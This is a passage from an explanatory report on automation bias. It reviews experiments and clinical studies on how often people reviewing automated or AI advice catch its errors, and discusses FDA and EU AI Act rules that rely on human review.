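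On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source, and students showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. A similar test with 69 students and a car's warning system gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had probably failed to check the gauges, since people who clearly saw both sources weighed them sensibly.

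The scenarios described the contradiction, however, so reviewers did not have to find it themselves. A clerk who reads "the agent reports a match, but the totals are $12,400 and $10,400" only has to decide which source to believe. If she opens the invoice and the order herself, she also has to notice that the totals differ.

### People who opened the readings and followed the aid

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something failed, an automated aid named the cause and suggested a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the software recorded every reading they opened.

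The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In the main session, the aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to report two, and gave a false diagnosis for the last one. Of the 23 students in the analysis, 17 followed the false diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. Most of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed to check it, but a fifth had. Students who caught the false diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

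Half the students saw the aid miss two faults during training. The first time it missed a fault in the main session, 18% of these students overlooked the fault too, compared with 80% of the others. But the experience did not change how many accepted the false diagnosis. Similarly, a reviewer who has caught an agent leaving things out may look harder for omissions but still accept its false statements.

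*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a newer version of the same simulation. In the first experiment, 42 students had one of three kinds of aid and 14 had none. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a false one.

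Eighteen of the 42 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and the kind of aid made no significant difference. Without an aid, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most people could identify it from the readings. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

Opening all the readings did not guarantee that students would catch the false diagnosis. The catch rate among students who checked everything was at most 69% (24 of 35), which assumes that all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had checked everything.

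Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking in what they showed.

To test this explanation, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading and five had opened them all.

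Four of those five students couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have been true if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fifth student reported the contradictory readings correctly but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

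Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something and fail to notice it. Five people are too few to show how common this is, and because they answered after making their decisions, their answers may reflect those decisions as well as what they saw. Still, their answers and the reading times from the first experiment make this a plausible explanation for many of these errors.

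| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the false diagnosis | Of those, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 12.5% | 45% |

A company that logs whether the clerk opened the order would count the people in the last column as careful reviewers. Having the clerk enter the totals herself would test her attention better, but no one tried anything like this in these experiments.

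Manzey and colleagues' experiments offer some support for exposing reviewers to errors. In the second, half the students had met one false diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Only 4.5% of them accepted a false diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.5% of the others. Their trust in the aid partly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed more thorough. Among students who worked through four blocks of faults, those who had seen the early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. The sessions lasted at most two hours, so it is unknown whether the effect would last through months of correct summaries.

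Experienced professionals can also miss an aid's errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. An aid helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without one, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying where the ice was.

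### Clinicians with the patient's findings in front of them

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 226 saw AI predictions with explanations while 231 saw predictions alone. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

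Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased. One version of the AI diagnosed heart failure in any patient with a high enough body mass index. The patient descriptions included symptoms and other findings, so clinicians could have reached a diagnosis without the AI. About 73% of their diagnoses were right when they had no AI prediction.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw standard predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that drop. If these effects held in practice, the losses would cancel out the gains once about 28% of cases came from a biased model.

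The findings were part of each case, so lack of access can't explain the errors. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a clinician skipped a finding, misread it, or considered it and deferred to the AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) studied this by recording physicians as they thought aloud. In the study, 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians received both correct and incorrect AI advice on patient cases. Wrong decisions often came from physicians failing to monitor their own reasoning while they assessed the advice. A physician who doesn't notice that she has stopped forming her own view has little reason to recheck the patient's findings.

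Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had recently been trained to use AI. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% with unaltered advice and 73% with the errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 percentage points.

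As in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the doctors had both the case descriptions and the advice. The training probably resembled what many hospitals would offer, and a large effect remained despite it. The trial had no group that received advice without training, so it can't show how much the training helped.

### Messages and summaries that doctors correct

A written case puts everything relevant on a page or two. In a clinic, the information may be spread across years of notes, and the doctor has to decide how much to read before approving a text.

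In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary-care doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts. Four drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of them on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the message, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited.

A doctor who leaves a draft unchanged may never have looked at the patient's record, or may have looked and missed the contradiction. Telling these apart requires a log of what she opened and, given the life-support experiments, some test of what she took in. Showing the relevant entry on screen helps if she never looked at the record, but does little if she has already looked at that entry.

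Studies of live systems often measure how much reviewers edit, which is a poor substitute for the share of errors they catch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts they did use needed editing. Researchers often measured the amount of changed text and the length of the message. But correcting a wrong dose could prevent an injury by changing a single digit, a smaller edit than softening the tone of the reply and missing the error.

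Physicians at Stanford piloted a system that summarizes patients' hospital stays and cites the record. It produced 1,274 summaries. Physicians reviewed 100 of them and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented statements) in 2%.

These figures show that doctors noticed a fair number of problems, but not what share they caught, because physicians can't report errors they missed. The true rate of summaries with inaccuracies was 25% if the physicians recognized 80% of them, and 50% if they recognized only 40%. The figure for omissions is even less certain because omissions are harder to find.

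A hospital could estimate the missing number by having a second physician review the same summaries independently. Suppose the first finds 20 inaccuracies, the second finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. The first physician caught 12 of the 18 that the second found, so her estimated catch rate is 67%, and the estimated total is

20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that an error one physician misses is no harder for the other to find. But both physicians will tend to miss subtle errors, so the method overstates the catch rate and understates the total number of errors. Planting errors avoids this problem if they resemble real ones.

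An error can end up in the record even after a reviewer notices it. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a patient in London was invited to diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. An AI tool had added the diagnosis to a summary of his medical records. An NHS representative told Fortune that a staff member had noticed the mistake while reviewing the summary, but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The representative called it a one-off case of human error.

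The reviewer in this case noticed the error, but it still ended up in the saved record. A study that only asked her whether the summary was right would have counted the error as caught, even though an audit of saved records would have counted it as missed. Her software could have guarded against this by withdrawing the original summary once she began to correct it, or by asking her to confirm each new diagnosis before it entered the record. The patient eventually exposed the error because he knew he wasn't diabetic, but he might not have recognized a false entry about an old blood test.

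### Checking extracted data against a paper

Reviewers do better in some kinds of work. To prepare a systematic review, which combines the results of many studies, people copy details such as the number of patients and the size of each effect from published papers into a table. A second person usually checks the entries against the papers. This comparison is the checker's whole job, so they have the papers open throughout.

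Li, Saldanha and colleagues (2019) tested whether links to the source make data extraction more accurate. Their software, the Data Abstraction Assistant, lets one person mark the place in a paper that supports an entry so that a second person can jump to it. In a randomized trial, pairs of people extracted data in three ways. One person extracted the data and the other checked it using the software, they did the same without the software, or both extracted everything separately and then settled their differences.

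About 17%, 16% and 15% of entries were wrong, in that order, so the links didn't make the results more accurate. Neither kind of human check brought errors close to zero. If the first person picked results from the wrong time point, a link to those results can mislead the checker, just as the agent's link to last year's order can.

Gartlehner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data for six systematic reviews. In one, versions of Claude extracted the data and a person checked each entry against the paper. In the other, people did both steps. Across 63 studies and 9,341 pieces of data, 91% of entries were correct with the model and 89% without it. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with the model and 2.7% without it. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

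This is good evidence that the combination works about as well as two people. But it doesn't give a catch rate for the checkers, because the final accuracy depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If 9% of entries are wrong at the end, the checkers may have caught 70% of the errors from a model that got 30% wrong, or none of the errors from a model that got 9% wrong. (Both examples assume that they introduced no new errors.)

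Several features of the task probably help the checker. Each entry asks for one specific thing, such as the number of patients who dropped out, so the checker knows what to look for and an omission shows up as an empty cell. The papers are public and usually contain an answer two people can agree on. The checker also doesn't have to do another task at the same time, such as steering a simulated aircraft or seeing the next patient. A doctor reading a summary of a ten-day hospital stay has none of these advantages, unless her hospital turns the summary into a list of specific entries to check.

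The studies also measured different things. The medical experiments counted only decisions on advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong, while the extraction studies counted all entries, most of which were correct from the start. Equally attentive people could therefore score 91% accuracy in an extraction study and catch a third of the errors in a medical experiment.

### Rules that rely on a person's review

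The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on it. Another is that the software doesn't analyze medical images.

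In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how developers can meet the review condition. They should describe in plain language what the software is for, which patient information it uses, how its methods work and what evidence supports them. The professional should also be able to see when important patient information is missing.

The exemption's condition concerns what the professional is able to do. The students in the life-support experiments could review the basis of every diagnosis, and in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 18 who went wrong had opened all of that information. Software can therefore meet the condition while its users accept many of its errors. This matters more under the exemption than it would elsewhere, because the clinician's review partly replaces the agency's.

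People in several experiments did catch errors once they looked closely, so the condition still has some use. But a developer who claims that professionals can review its software's advice should be able to show that they reject it when it is wrong. A trial with planted errors could test whether they do before the software is released, much like Biro and colleagues' test with drafted messages.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties begin on December 2, 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such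 as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

Skitka's second experiment is a fairly direct test of the provision on awareness. Teaching people about automation bias worked better than telling them they must verify, so the legislators had some reason to mention the bias. But the trained students still followed about 43% of the wrong instructions. A hospital that trained its staff on automation bias but didn't record what share of errors they caught would have little evidence that their oversight was effective.

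For one use, the article goes further. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, nobody may generally act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The word "separately" is important. If each person catches 57% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.43² = 0.815,

or about 82%. Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen, a computer's advice and one set of controls, did no better than people working alone. Two officers who look at the same pair of photographs under the same label "match" could easily make the same mistake, even in separate rooms. Asking one of them to compare the photographs before seeing the system's verdict would make the second opinion more independent.
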